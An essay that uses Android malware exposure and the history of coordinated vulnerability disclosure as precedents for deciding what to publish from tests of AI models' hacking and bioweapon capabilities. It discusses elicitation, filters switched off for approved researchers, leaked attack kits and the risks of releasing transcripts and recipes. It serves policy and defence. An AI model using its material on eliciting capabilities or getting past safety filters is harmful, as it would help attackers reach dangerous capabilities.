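# Android malware exposure and exploit disclosure as precedents for publishing tests of dangerous AI capabilities

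## What there is to disclose in malware research and in AI testing

Security research produces knowledge that defenders and attackers can both use. Analysts who take apart malicious phone apps publish their findings so that others can detect them. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software have argued for decades about when to make those flaws public. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent testers now check whether new AI models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. If they find that a model could, they face a similar decision about what to disclose, to whom and when.

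Anthropic faced that decision in April 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training set it to work overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

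Anthropic published some of this material and withheld the rest, so asking whether it "published the result" is not very useful without saying which part. It published the overall finding, the general set-up of the test and full accounts of a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed, one of them 27 years old. It also explained two attacks on old Linux flaws step by step, reasoning that fixes had been out for more than a year. It withheld the details of the remaining flaws, over 99% of what the model had found, because no fix existed yet. For some of these it printed a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but once the document is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic held the same document in April. Anthropic promised to publish these documents no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting each flaw to the software's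 maintainers. It made the model itself available only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

### The terms

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance by damaging a computer or getting into it without permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists viruses and spyware among its forms. A torch app that secretly copies the phone owner's text messages is also malware. Malware analysis means taking apart a malicious program that is already in use to learn what it does and how to detect it. Analysts often publish indicators of compromise, which are traces that defenders use to recognise an infection, such as a file's hash or the address of a server the program contacts.

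A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, had one for 17 years in code that copied incoming network data into a space too small to hold it. Exploit code is a working program that uses a vulnerability. Mythos Preview wrote exploit code for the FreeBSD flaw, and the program gave an outsider complete control of the server. The research group Epoch AI points out that an attack needs both a vulnerability and exploit code.

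A proof of concept is a step between finding a flaw and building a usable exploit. It shows that the flaw is real, often only by crashing the program, and turning it into a usable exploit can take much more work. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far AI models could get with 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It graded them on 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choosing. Eight publicly available models reached the faulty code almost every time and triggered between 5 and 27 of the 41 flaws. None of them ran code of the attacker's choosing in the main test, while Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, did so on 18 flaws. A researcher who publishes a crash therefore gives away far less than one who publishes a full exploit chain, even if both call their work an exploit.

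A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

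Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. It can raise or lower a score considerably. When Lee and Brumley's software sent models reminders during a run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the V8 engine on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester did not try hard enough.

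Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop misuse of a model. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 898 known vulnerabilities with OpenAI's filters switched off, under an access programme for approved researchers, and the model wrote working exploits for 120. With the default filters on, it wrote none, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. This second run used ordinary prompts, so it did not measure how well the filters work against someone trying to get round them.

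An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that determine its output) anyone can download, run and modify. A hospital could run one on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building. But a malicious user can also modify the model to remove its safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public.

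### The layers of an evaluation

An evaluation produces several kinds of information, and evaluators can publish or withhold each separately. The most familiar is the headline result, such as AISI's finding that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level hacking exercises 73% of the time. Defenders and attackers can both learn from such a result that something is possible, but it contains no instructions.

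The method covers which version of the model the testers used, how many tasks they set, how they scored the answers and whether safeguards were active. Without these details, a reader cannot judge the headline result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 reporting criteria for tests of chemical and biological capability, drafted with feedback from 23 outside experts. Under one criterion, testers should publish at least one sample question with an answer, but they may black out the dangerous parts. The paper's example hides the pathogen, the modification and the laboratory steps but still shows how hard the question is. Where even this would reveal too much, McCaslin and colleagues want an independent body, such as a government institute, to see the full details and add a statement to the published report. They are concerned about information hazards, which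 are risks that arise from the spread of true information.

Cybersecurity researchers often publish their test tasks, the exercises themselves, if the underlying flaws are old. Wang and colleagues drew ExploitGym entirely from public databases, included only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, and promised to withhold any new flaws the tests revealed until a patch existed or 90 days had passed. Publishing tasks also creates a problem that has little to do with attackers. Models learn from public text, so a published exercise can become a test of memory. For this reason, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, built five nonpublic test environments and used some vulnerabilities that they had reported privately and that were still unpatched.

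Transcripts record what the model did, command by command. Lee and Brumley published their code, their test environments, and the transcripts of the publicly available models. The transcript of a successful run contains the exploit, or enough to rebuild it. Wang and colleagues warn that failed runs also carry risk, because a skilled attacker could finish a partial attempt.

The elicitation recipe is the exact combination of prompts, tools and training used to obtain a score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers may leave parts of it out of their reports because the details might help attackers or might be worth money. Outside readers cannot tell which reason applies, and the paper recommends giving the full recipe to an independent third party. Recipes also differ in how much they reveal. The prompt that Carlini and colleagues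 used essentially asks the model to find a security vulnerability in a program, which anyone with access to the model could have guessed. A recipe for retraining a model on specialist data would reveal more.

The last layer is the model's weights. Publishing them gives people the capability itself, while publishing the other layers gives them evidence about it or help in using it. The developer of an open-weight model has already published the weights, so a tester can only decide what to do with the other layers.

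### Three correspondences

How do these layers line up with what security researchers publish? Three correspondences look plausible. They are hypotheses, and each of them strains somewhere.

Analysing malware in circulation resembles reporting the behaviour of an open-weight model that has already been released, because analysts can obtain and examine either one without permission. Tse and colleagues list among the benefits of open weights that outsiders can use the same tools as an adversary to check a model for flaws and for gaps between its developer's claims and its behaviour. The likeness weakens in how the findings can be used. An indicator of compromise lets an antivirus program block a malicious file on millions of phones, but nothing comparable can block a copy of a model running on an attacker's own computer. Unlike malware, a general-purpose model also has many legitimate users.

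Reporting a safeguard failure in a closed model resembles reporting a software vulnerability, because the finder can tell someone who is able to fix it. If a tester finds a way past the filters on GPT-5.5, OpenAI can change the filters for every user at once. Makers of ordinary software are often in a weaker position, because their customers have to install the patch and attackers can study it to locate the flaw. But a software patch removes the flaw, while a better filter leaves the model's underlying capability in place, where another bypass could expose it. The comparison mostly fails for open-weight models, because a developer's fix works only for those who choose to adopt it.

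Publishing exploit code resembles publishing tasks, transcripts or elicitation recipes, because each can give someone who knows only that something is possible the means of doing it. A task built on a long-patched flaw gives an attacker little, and a transcript is specific to its target. A recipe may be more dangerous than most exploit code, which loses its value as people patch the one flaw it uses, while a good recipe could work on many targets and perhaps on the next model as well. How far this holds is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between cyberattacks and biology, where patches mostly do not exist.

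### What attackers already know

Researchers using free tools have exposed a good deal of Android malware. The argument for publishing their findings is that the malware's developers already have it and know what it does. They learn from an analyst's report that somebody has noticed the malware, and maybe how, but most of the new information is for phone owners, app stores and antivirus companies.

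A capability test may reveal a dangerous ability that few people knew existed. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits; according to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, the company had written that its best model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Attackers could hardly have known about an ability that the developer had only just discovered. This is the main reason the comparison with Android is open to dispute.

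What attackers gain from learning about a dangerous capability depends on whether they have access to the model. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing technology already poses, and the same concept can be applied to releasing a finding. An outsider who read about Mythos Preview in April 2026 could not use it. With an open-weight model, the outsider may already have a copy and lack only the knowledge of what it can do, which a headline result, or more likely a recipe, would supply. This complicates the first correspondence, because an open-weight model can circulate for months before anyone, including its developer, discovers everything it can do.

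A newly revealed capability also does not stay rare for long. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) predicted that models on the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, a window that opened in November. Estimates like these suggest that keeping a capability secret delays its spread by months.

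People who accept all of this still disagree about what testers should do. Advocates of open publication want testers to publish their results, methods and tasks, much as malware analysts share theirs. Advocates of coordinated disclosure want testers to tell the people who can fix or defend something first, and the public after a fix or a deadline. Advocates of withholding would publish the conclusion but never the operational details, which they would show at most to a trusted third party.

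## How open tools exposed Android malware, and how fast

Advocates of open publication cite malware analysts as their example, and anyone with a laptop and some patience can do much of what these analysts do. An Android app comes as a single file that a phone owner or researcher can copy and take apart with free software. It is harder to say whether this has exposed malware quickly, because finding a malicious app, understanding it, telling the public and getting it off people's phones are separate jobs that take very different amounts of time.

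### Taking an app apart

Suppose an analyst receives the message-copying torch app mentioned earlier. The file is an APK, Android's package format, which is essentially a zip archive. It holds compiled code, images and a manifest, which lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. Apktool, written by Ryszard Wiśniewski and now maintained by Connor Tumbleson, unpacks the archive and turns the manifest back into readable text. A torch app that requests permission to read text messages and use the internet deserves a closer look, although many legitimate apps also request more permissions than they need.

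The manifest shows what the app is allowed to do, but the analyst has to read the code to see how it uses that permission. JADX, by a developer known as Skylot, converts compiled Android code into readable Java. The analyst looks for the place where the torch app reads messages and traces where the text goes, perhaps to a web address written into the code. Androguard, by Anthony Desnos and Geoffroy Gueguen, does similar work from Python scripts, which suits an analyst comparing thousands of apps. REMnux's *Android*, a manual page for a free malware-analysis toolkit, lists all three tools under the Apache licence, so anyone may use and change them.

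Malware authors expect analysts to read their code, so some hide parts of it. In *Android reverse engineering tools* (2017), Apvrille, an antivirus analyst at the security company Fortinet, describes a malicious app called Ztorg that stored its text as unreadable bytes and decoded them with its own routine. Apvrille wrote a script that found each use of the routine and restored the readable text. Other apps leave the harmful code out of the package and download it later, so analysts can't find it by reading the original file.

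So the analyst also runs the app, on a simulated phone or a spare handset with no valuable data. Frida, which Ole André Vadla Ravnås created and the mobile-security company NowSecure sponsors, attaches to a running app and lets the analyst watch or alter individual functions. It could log each message the torch app reads before the app encrypts it. Apvrille also routed a test phone's traffic through a computer that posed as the remote server, which made encrypted messages readable, except in apps that accept only one specific certificate. MobSF (Mobile Security Framework), a project Ajin Abraham started, automates much of this. Users upload an app and get a report on its permissions, code and behaviour, but an analyst still has to decide whether the behaviour is malicious.

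Finally, the analyst publishes the torch app's indicators of compromise, such as file hashes, and often a detection rule. A hash matches only one exact file, so an attacker can defeat it by changing a single byte. The rule tends to stay useful for longer because it describes features that many versions share, such as a distinctive function name.

Amnesty International's Security Lab maintains the Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT), released in 2021, which searches a phone's data or backups for published indicators of malware, mostly spyware used against journalists and activists. A match is good evidence of infection, but a clean result only means that MVT found none of the known indicators. Unlike ordinary open-source licences, MVT's licence requires users to get consent from the person whose data they examine.

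### Sharing samples

An analyst with only one malware sample can write a rule that detects it, but may not know whether the rule will detect others. In 2012, Yajin Zhou and Xuxian Jiang of North Carolina State University tried to address this problem in *Dissecting Android Malware*, the paper behind the Android Malware Genome Project. They collected 1,260 malicious apps from 49 families (groups of apps that share malicious code) and tested four mobile antivirus products on them. The best product detected 79.6% of the samples and the worst detected 20.2%, a gap that customers could hardly have discovered themselves.

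Zhou and Jiang shared the samples with other researchers but asked them to verify their identities first. They stopped sharing in December 2015, citing a lack of resources and the graduation of the students on the project. They did not give misuse of the collection as a reason.

AndroZoo, run by the University of Luxembourg, is a much larger successor. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of how to test malware classifiers fairly, reported that it held more than 22.6 million apps, including harmless ones, from Google Play and other stores such as Anzhi and AppChina. *TESSERACT* calls AndroZoo publicly available, but researchers have to apply for a key, use the apps only for research and not pass them on.

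VirusTotal, which Google has owned since 2012, relies on its users to supply files. Anyone can upload a file for free and see which of several dozen antivirus engines flag it as malicious. Downloading files that other people uploaded generally requires a paid account or an academic arrangement. The engines often give different results, particularly for aggressive advertising software, so researchers have to choose how many detections are enough to count a file as malware. Malware authors can also use VirusTotal to test whether their latest version gets past the engines, or look up a file's hash to learn whether somebody has already found it.

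Malware research is therefore less open than its reputation suggests. Analysts publish findings, indicators and tools, but they usually vet requesters or charge a fee before sharing working samples. AI testers who want to publish a headline result but restrict the transcripts are proposing a fairly similar arrangement.

### From first infection to removal

The DroidDream malware was the first large test of how quickly Google could clean up its store. In early 2011 somebody copied popular apps, added malicious code and uploaded them to Android Market, as Google Play was then called. The code took full control of phones through known flaws that Google had fixed in newer versions of Android. Many phones had not received the update, a problem that returned with the Stagefright flaws in 2015. On 1 March a Reddit user noticed that the wrong publisher was offering familiar apps, and the news site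 Android Police reported it the same day. The security company Lookout then found more infected apps, bringing the total to over 50.

Google said it removed the apps within minutes of becoming aware of them. On 5 March it announced that it was also deleting them remotely from people's phones and sending out an update to undo the damage. This was extremely fast compared with most later cases, but the developer of one of the copied apps said he had reported the fake to Google through several channels more than a week earlier and heard nothing. Google was counting from when the right people noticed the apps, which by then had been downloaded at least 50,000 times.

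Midnight Mimosa took much longer to expose. Antoniuk (2026), in *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware*, reports that the Romanian security company Bitdefender published its findings on 8 October 2026, after observing the malware for roughly two years on thousands of devices in more than 150 countries. Somebody had built it into the phones' firmware, the basic software installed before sale. It ran with system privileges and secretly installed at least 32 apps disguised as weather, note-taking and other utilities. Some of these loaded real advertisements in invisible windows and collected money for the views. Bitdefender could not determine who had added the malware or at what point between factory and shop.

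Bitdefender saw infections over the two years, but that doesn't show that its analysts understood the campaign from the start and kept quiet about it. Still, the malware operated for a long time before buyers had any public warning. *Some cheap Android phones are shipping with malware baked in* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the malware switched off the Google Play Store just before installing an app, probably to avoid Play Protect, Google's built-in malware scanner.

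Publication did not remove the malware from the phones either. Owners cannot uninstall Midnight Mimosa in the normal way. Oberoi writes that a technically skilled owner could disable it from a connected computer or replace the firmware, but thinks most people would realistically have to buy a new phone. One of the infected models cost about $180, and people who buy phones at that price cannot easily afford another.

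In February 2026, researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky gave similar advice to owners of tablets infected with Keenadu, another firmware backdoor, telling them to stop using the devices. TechRadar's *A dangerous new Android backdoor has been found* reports that Kaspersky had identified about 13,000 infected devices. Malicious apps connected with the campaign disappeared from Google Play. Google said that Play Protect automatically protected users from known versions of the malware, according to Android Authority's *Multiple brands of Android tablets shipped with built-in malware* (2026). Both the advice and Google's statement can be right, because a scanner may block known malicious behaviour without being able to repair the firmware underneath. According to NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, the malicious code in the worst cases sits in a write-protected part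 of the device that the owner cannot change.

Kaspersky's publication did at least help other defenders. Sophos, a British security company, found Keenadu on customers' devices later that month and used Kaspersky's description to explain what the malware did.

An older case suggests that publicity doesn't always stop the people behind the malware. Kaspersky described an Android trojan called Triada in 2016. Schneier's *Backdoor Built into Android Firmware* recounts that criminals got a version preinstalled on new phones the following year, and that Google's researchers confirmed this only later.

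Few reports give enough dates to separate discovery from publication, but Cleafy's *DroidBot* (2024), about a banking trojan, does. The Italian company found the malware in late October 2024, traced it back to June and published on 4 December. DroidBot had therefore gone unnoticed for about four months, and the public heard of it five or six weeks after Cleafy did. Cleafy presumably spent part of those weeks analysing the malware, so publishing as soon as it finished would have saved less time than finding the malware sooner.

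### How long malicious apps last

Individual cases may be unusual, but the largest measurement covers 11.7 million devices. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021; published at USENIX Security 2022) used records collected between January 2019 and February 2020 from devices running a NortonLifeLock security app. It counted a file as potentially harmful if at least four engines on VirusTotal flagged it, a category that includes intrusive advertising software as well as spyware and banking trojans.

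Harmful apps surprisingly lasted longer on Google Play than on other stores, averaging 77 days compared with 34. The other stores ranged from 28 days on Oppo's to 66 on Bazaar. Shen and colleagues suggest that attackers concentrate on Google Play because it has the most users, or that Google gives developers longer to remove offending code.

The researchers could not observe the stores directly, so they estimated these times from installations on Norton customers' phones. For each file and store, they counted the days between the first and last new installations. The true times are probably longer, because a store may have kept offering a file after the last recorded installation. The 77 days are better read as the time a harmful file stays available than as Google's response time to a report, although the abstract describes them as a delay between identification and removal. The count starts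 when the file first appears in Norton's records, and Google may have learned of the file much later or found it independently.

Another reason to think 77 days is too low is that the study tracked exact files, so a slightly altered version of an app counted as a new file. When Shen and colleagues instead followed 1,349 Google Play apps whose successive versions belonged to different malicious families, they found that those apps had lasted an average of 250 days. Some harmful apps also moved between stores. One appeared on Oppo's store in August 2019, where it infected three of the monitored phones, then on Vivo's, where it infected two. It reached Google Play in September and infected another 215 by late January. Oppo may have removed the app from its own store, but that would not have protected Google Play users.

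Harmful apps remained on phones for about 20 days after the security product had detected them, or 24 according to the paper's abstract. Android treats a security product as an ordinary app, which cannot delete other apps, so the product can only warn the owner. The delay therefore has little to do with analysis. Owners mostly acted quickly when the malware was a nuisance. They removed Koler, which displayed fake FBI warnings, after half an hour on average, but kept an advertising family called Airpush for three weeks. Harmful files also spread through backups. Samsung's phone-transfer app copied about 14,000 different ones to some 35,500 new phones, where they stayed for an average of 93 days.

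The 20-day average probably overstates how long a typical owner kept a harmful app. Shen and colleagues only included files seen at least twice on the same phone, which leaves out many apps that people deleted at once. Harmful apps also stayed on some phones for nearly all 416 days of the study, which raised the average. The sample included only people who had installed a security product, so the study doesn't cover phones that never showed a security warning.

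These records are almost seven years old, and newer studies cover only parts of the same subject. *Careful About What App Promotion Ads Recommend!* (2024) examined apps that advertise other, malicious apps. It found 190 apps that had no VirusTotal verdict when they were uploaded to Google Play in February but had one by August. One battery app, which its developers used to promote their other products, had more than 13 million downloads and has since been removed. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) studied Google's store for Chrome browser extensions, where extensions that broke the rules stayed up for a median of 581 days. This suggests that slow removal is not limited to phones.

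A large number of removals from Google Play is weak evidence of good malware detection, because Google also removes apps for other reasons and developers withdraw their own. Some studies still treat removal as a sign that an app was malicious. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested methods for finding mistakes in data labeled this way. Under the strictest definition, the removals these methods flagged as possible mistakes appeared among independently confirmed malware less than half as often as expected.

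"Rapid" therefore fairly describes some of the analysis, and Google's response in 2011 once it was paying attention. But campaigns go unnoticed for months or years, and it takes even longer until the last infected phone is clean. Better tools and freer publication can help people notice campaigns sooner, but they can do little about owners who ignore warnings or firmware that owners can't change.

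### Stolen code and published tools

The tools that expose malware can also help to make it. *Scaling Up* (2025), a study of automated malware detection, notes that people can use reverse-engineering tools to open a trustworthy app, insert malicious code and publish the result under a familiar name. DroidDream's creators did this, with these tools or others. Most analysts accept the risk because honest developers use the same tools and criminals could write their own without much difficulty.

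Some researchers and developers go further and publish working attack software. *AhMyth Android RAT, another open source Android RAT Tool available on GitHub* (Paganini, 2017) describes a remote access trojan (RAT) that its author had put online for anyone to download. A RAT gives an outsider control of a device while posing as something harmless. Two years later, the security company ESET found spyware built on AhMyth in a radio app on Google Play. Google removed the app within a day of ESET's report, but it reappeared later that month. Publication is unusually directly connected to misuse in this case because the criminals reused code that its author had deliberately released.

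Criminals' own code also leaks, usually without a researcher releasing it. Flying Eagle is a kit for building and controlling Android remote access trojans (RATs). It captures payment passwords, records the screen and displays fake login pages over real apps. Hunt.io and NetAskari reported in *Flying Eagle Android RAT*, published in late July 2026, that somebody had stolen the kit's source code and nearly 200 customer databases early that year. The code had been circulating on Telegram since at least February, almost six months before the report. One seller offered a repaired version for about $2,000, and in April another channel gave a copy away.

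The investigation started when NetAskari, an independent journalist, found a fake Chinese police app. Hunt.io, a company that scans the internet for criminals' servers, set up the kit in isolation and looked for features its control panels shared. A page title combined with an unusual redirect led to 158 servers, and a certificate bundled with the kit led to 12 more. The leak therefore helped defenders too, as did one in 2024, when Hunt.io found the complete source code of a banking trojan called ERMAC on an unprotected server. *Hunt.io Exposes and Analyzes ERMAC V3.0 Banking Trojan Full Source Code Leak* explains how the company used the code to find control panels still in operation.

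It is uncertain whether the Flying Eagle leak increased crime. Hunt.io and NetAskari write that the theft led to several modified versions, and the Telegram channels that repaired and distributed the stolen code are good evidence of this. The 170 servers are weaker evidence, because nobody has established a direct causal link between them and the circulating code, according to SC Media's *Flying Eagle Android RAT source code circulates on Telegram* (2026). A chat posted on Telegram in February mentioned access to 189 Flying Eagle servers, so the kit seems to have had plenty of paying users before its code leaked, and some of the 170 servers may belong to them.

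In November 2026 the security company CloudSEK reported on Godfather Tech, a Telegram seller whose toolkit imitates 182 banks. The Hacker News' *Android Malware Targets 182 Banks and Uses AI to Find Victims* (2026) notes that Godfather Tech is unrelated to GodFather, an older banking trojan. CloudSEK had found an exposed folder of the seller's development files. IntelFusions' *Leaked files expose Android fraud kit aimed at 182 banks* (2026) relays CloudSEK's finding that code in the folder connected six brands, including Flying Eagle, Galaxy V6 and Mighty Eagle 2.0. The names that the original programmer had given to parts of the code, such as one for recording payment passwords, stayed the same across brands. Buyers could change an app's name, icon and signature, but they had left the names inside the code unchanged.

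CloudSEK's evidence shows that the six brands share code, but not that the theft in early 2026 produced them. The oldest Flying Eagle files in the folder date from July 2025, before the reported theft, and the newest brand's files date from October 2026. Some sellers may have copied the leaked version, while others may have bought or licensed the code earlier. The folder also contained signs that the seller had hidden an administrator account in the product, which would let the seller spy on its own customers.

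Other leaks are consistent with the view that free code spreads malware, but they don't prove it. Silent Push, a threat-intelligence company, says that servers controlling an Android trojan called HookBot spread widely after its builder leaked in 2023. Security Affairs' *HeroRAT* describes an earlier trojan whose code appeared free on Telegram in March 2018, after which various groups made their own variants. Sales continued despite the free code. In June 2018, the seller of HeroRat, a related trojan, was charging between $25 and $100 for the finished product and $650 for its source code, according to WeLiveSecurity (2018), ESET's news site. Buyers were presumably paying for a working product and technical support.

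None of these leaks came from a researcher deciding to publish. They are evidence of what happens when a complete, maintained attack kit becomes free, and a typical malware report doesn't contain such a kit. For AI testing, the closer comparison is a leak of model weights or of a full elicitation recipe.

### Who did the work

Volunteers maintain some of the tools and occasionally make the first discovery, as the Reddit user and NetAskari did, but most of the exposures described here came from companies. *AndroTruth* (2025) compiles malware samples using experts' technical reports from firms such as Kaspersky, Lookout, Zimperium and ThreatFabric. These firms have a commercial reason to publish, since a widely read report advertises their products, and to concentrate on threats to paying customers. Banking trojans and spyware make up nearly 70% of AndroTruth's samples, which may reflect what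 criminals do, what companies choose to write about, or both.

There are exceptions where no customer is likely to pay. *Something to Remember Us By*, from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, analyses spyware found on the phone of a man the Russian authorities had detained, and prints parts of the decompiled code. People like him rely heavily on universities and charities, and free tools probably matter more to those groups than to Kaspersky.

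Companies use the free tools too. Apvrille called Apktool and several others "must-haves" for Android analysis, but also used JEB, a commercial decompiler. NortonLifeLock used commercial products to handle apps that detect when someone is examining them. The larger difference is that companies can see how widely an app has spread. Analysts can use JADX to work out what a suspicious app does once somebody has found it, but not to discover that the app is on thousands of phones in 150 countries. Bitdefender and Norton could see this because their software was already running on customers' devices.

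Google has the most power to act on a finding. It can remove an app from its store, block it through Play Protect and in some cases delete it from phones. A volunteer who finds a malicious app can warn the public without anyone's permission, but usually needs Google to stop more people from installing it. Google also investigates malware itself. It says in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) that it and industry partners dismantled a network of infected devices that a hardware manufacturer, Videostrong, had built and run for profit. Its Android security team also contributed the public entry on GodFather in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE (2025), an American non-profit organisation.

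## How security researchers came to publish flaws after a delay

A malware analyst can usually publish at once, because the malware's creators already know what it does. A researcher who finds a vulnerability in ordinary software has a harder choice, because publishing may reveal the flaw to attackers before users can protect themselves. Most researchers now tell the software's maker first and publish after a fix or a deadline. They settled on this practice, called coordinated disclosure, after about twenty years of argument. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero team and Anthropic, two prominent followers of the practice, announced much shorter deadlines.

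### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

In the early 1990s, someone who found a software flaw usually reported it to the vendor (the company that made the software) or to CERT, a coordination centre that Carnegie Mellon University set up in 1988 after a worm disabled a good part of the early internet. CERT generally warned the public only once the vendor had a fix. Vendors lost little by delaying, so flaws that attackers were already sharing with each other could stay unfixed for months or years. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people published the details of flaws, often with exploit code. This practice came to be called full disclosure. Its supporters argued that an administrator who knew about a flaw could at least switch off the affected service. They also expected vendors to fix flaws faster once their customers were reading about them.

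Full disclosure put pressure on vendors, but it also gave the details to people who could never have found the flaw themselves. In 2000 Rain Forest Puppy, a pseudonymous researcher, offered a compromise called RFPolicy. The finder of a flaw would write privately to the software's maintainer, who had five working days to reply. The finder was free to publish if no reply came, but a maintainer who replied and kept the finder informed could negotiate for more time. Finders could enforce the policy only by publishing.

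CERT also moved to a compromise. Vendors had been able to postpone its publication of a flaw by doing nothing, but in October 2000 it announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Vendors could still ask for more time, and CERT allowed exceptions, for example when attackers were already using a flaw or when the fix required a change to a technical standard. It did not distribute exploit code.

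Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked full disclosure in an October 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Worms such as Code Red and Nimda had just infected hundreds of thousands of machines, and Culp blamed researchers who had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws these worms used. He argued that administrators need to know that a flaw exists and how to protect a system, but not how to attack it. Code Red fits this argument poorly, because most victims could have installed the fix before the worm appeared and hadn't. The security company eEye had published its account of the flaw on the day Microsoft released the patch, almost a month before the worm.

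People also disagreed about what to call the practice. In 2002 Steve Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake drafted a standard process for "responsible" disclosure. The internet standards body they sent it to did not adopt it, but the term came into common use. Many researchers disliked it because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, while a vendor could ignore a report for a year without being called irresponsible. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it, after failing to get Microsoft to commit to a fix within 60 days. Attackers were using the flaw within days. The next month Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated", which describes what the parties do without implying who is to blame if it goes wrong.

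Google founded Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gave every vendor 90 days, then published the flaw whether or not the vendor had fixed it. Because everyone had the same deadline, vendors had little to negotiate, but the policy was sometimes harsh at first. In January 2015, Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. A month later, it introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors that were about to release a fix. By January 2020, according to Project Zero's own count, vendors were fixing 97.7% of reported flaws within the deadline.

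Under the 90-day deadline, a vendor could take almost the full 90 days to release a patch, which left its customers hardly any time to install it before the details appeared. In 2021 Project Zero therefore adopted a "90+30" policy. If the vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it published them on day 90. The team expected to shorten these periods to 84 and 28 days the following year, but didn't change them until 2026.

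foo.be's *Acknowledging Reality in Vulnerability Disclosure*, a blog post that draws on about 25 years of work with vulnerabilities, argues that full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and quiet fixes by vendors all exist at the same time. People choose among them according to legal risk, money and how much time they have. An unpaid volunteer, for example, has less reason to wait for a slow vendor than a consultant under contract does. The post therefore calls it misleading to describe the history as steady progress away from full disclosure. It also promotes GCVE, a numbering system that accepts vulnerabilities however they became public, so it is not a neutral source. But it is hard to dispute that these practices coexist. When the owner of the Full Disclosure mailing list closed it in 2014, another researcher restarted it within a week.

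### Whether to publish the exploit as well

A researcher can describe a flaw but withhold the exploit code, as CERT did and as Culp wanted. Publishing the code lets administrators test whether their systems are vulnerable and makes it hard for a vendor to call the problem theoretical. It also saves attackers work, especially when the exploit is hard to write.

In April 2015, Joshua Drake of the mobile-security company Zimperium reported to Google the first of a group of flaws, known as Stagefright, in the part of Android that processes video. An attacker could send a specially made multimedia message and take control of some phones before the owner opened it. Drake included patches, which Google accepted into its own code within 48 hours. Zimperium announced the flaws in late July and estimated that they affected 950 million devices. It held back its exploit until September to give manufacturers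 and phone networks time to deliver the patches, then released it so that testers could check whether phones were still vulnerable. The published version targeted one older Android release and did not work on the newest.

Manufacturers and networks had to pass Google's patches on to customers, and for many phones they never did. A few more weeks of secrecy would not have helped the owners of those phones. The publicity probably did more for other owners, because within days of Drake's conference talk Google and Samsung promised monthly security updates. In early 2017 Google's head of Android security, Adrian Ludwig, said the company had not confirmed any infections through Stagefright. This suggests that the release did little harm, but newer versions of Android also made the flaws hard to exploit reliably, so it is weak evidence about exploits that work everywhere.

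In March 2021, Microsoft released emergency patches for the ProxyLogon flaws in Exchange, its email server software, while several groups were already using the flaws to break into servers. About a week later, the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, a code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours, saying that it broke the site's rules because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Some researchers complained that GitHub hosted plenty of exploit code for other companies' products. Others defended the removal because tens of thousands of Exchange servers were still unpatched.

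GitHub consulted its users and published a new policy in June 2021. The policy explicitly allows exploit code and malware samples posted for research. It forbids using GitHub in direct support of an unlawful attack, such as by hosting files that a malware campaign downloads. If attackers abuse research code very widely in this way, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring visitors to log in and only as a last resort by deleting it. The owner can appeal. This exception is for attacks that use GitHub itself. It's unclear whether GitHub could remove Jang's code again today, since attackers could have copied that code and used it without GitHub.

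### The PHP emergency of October 2026

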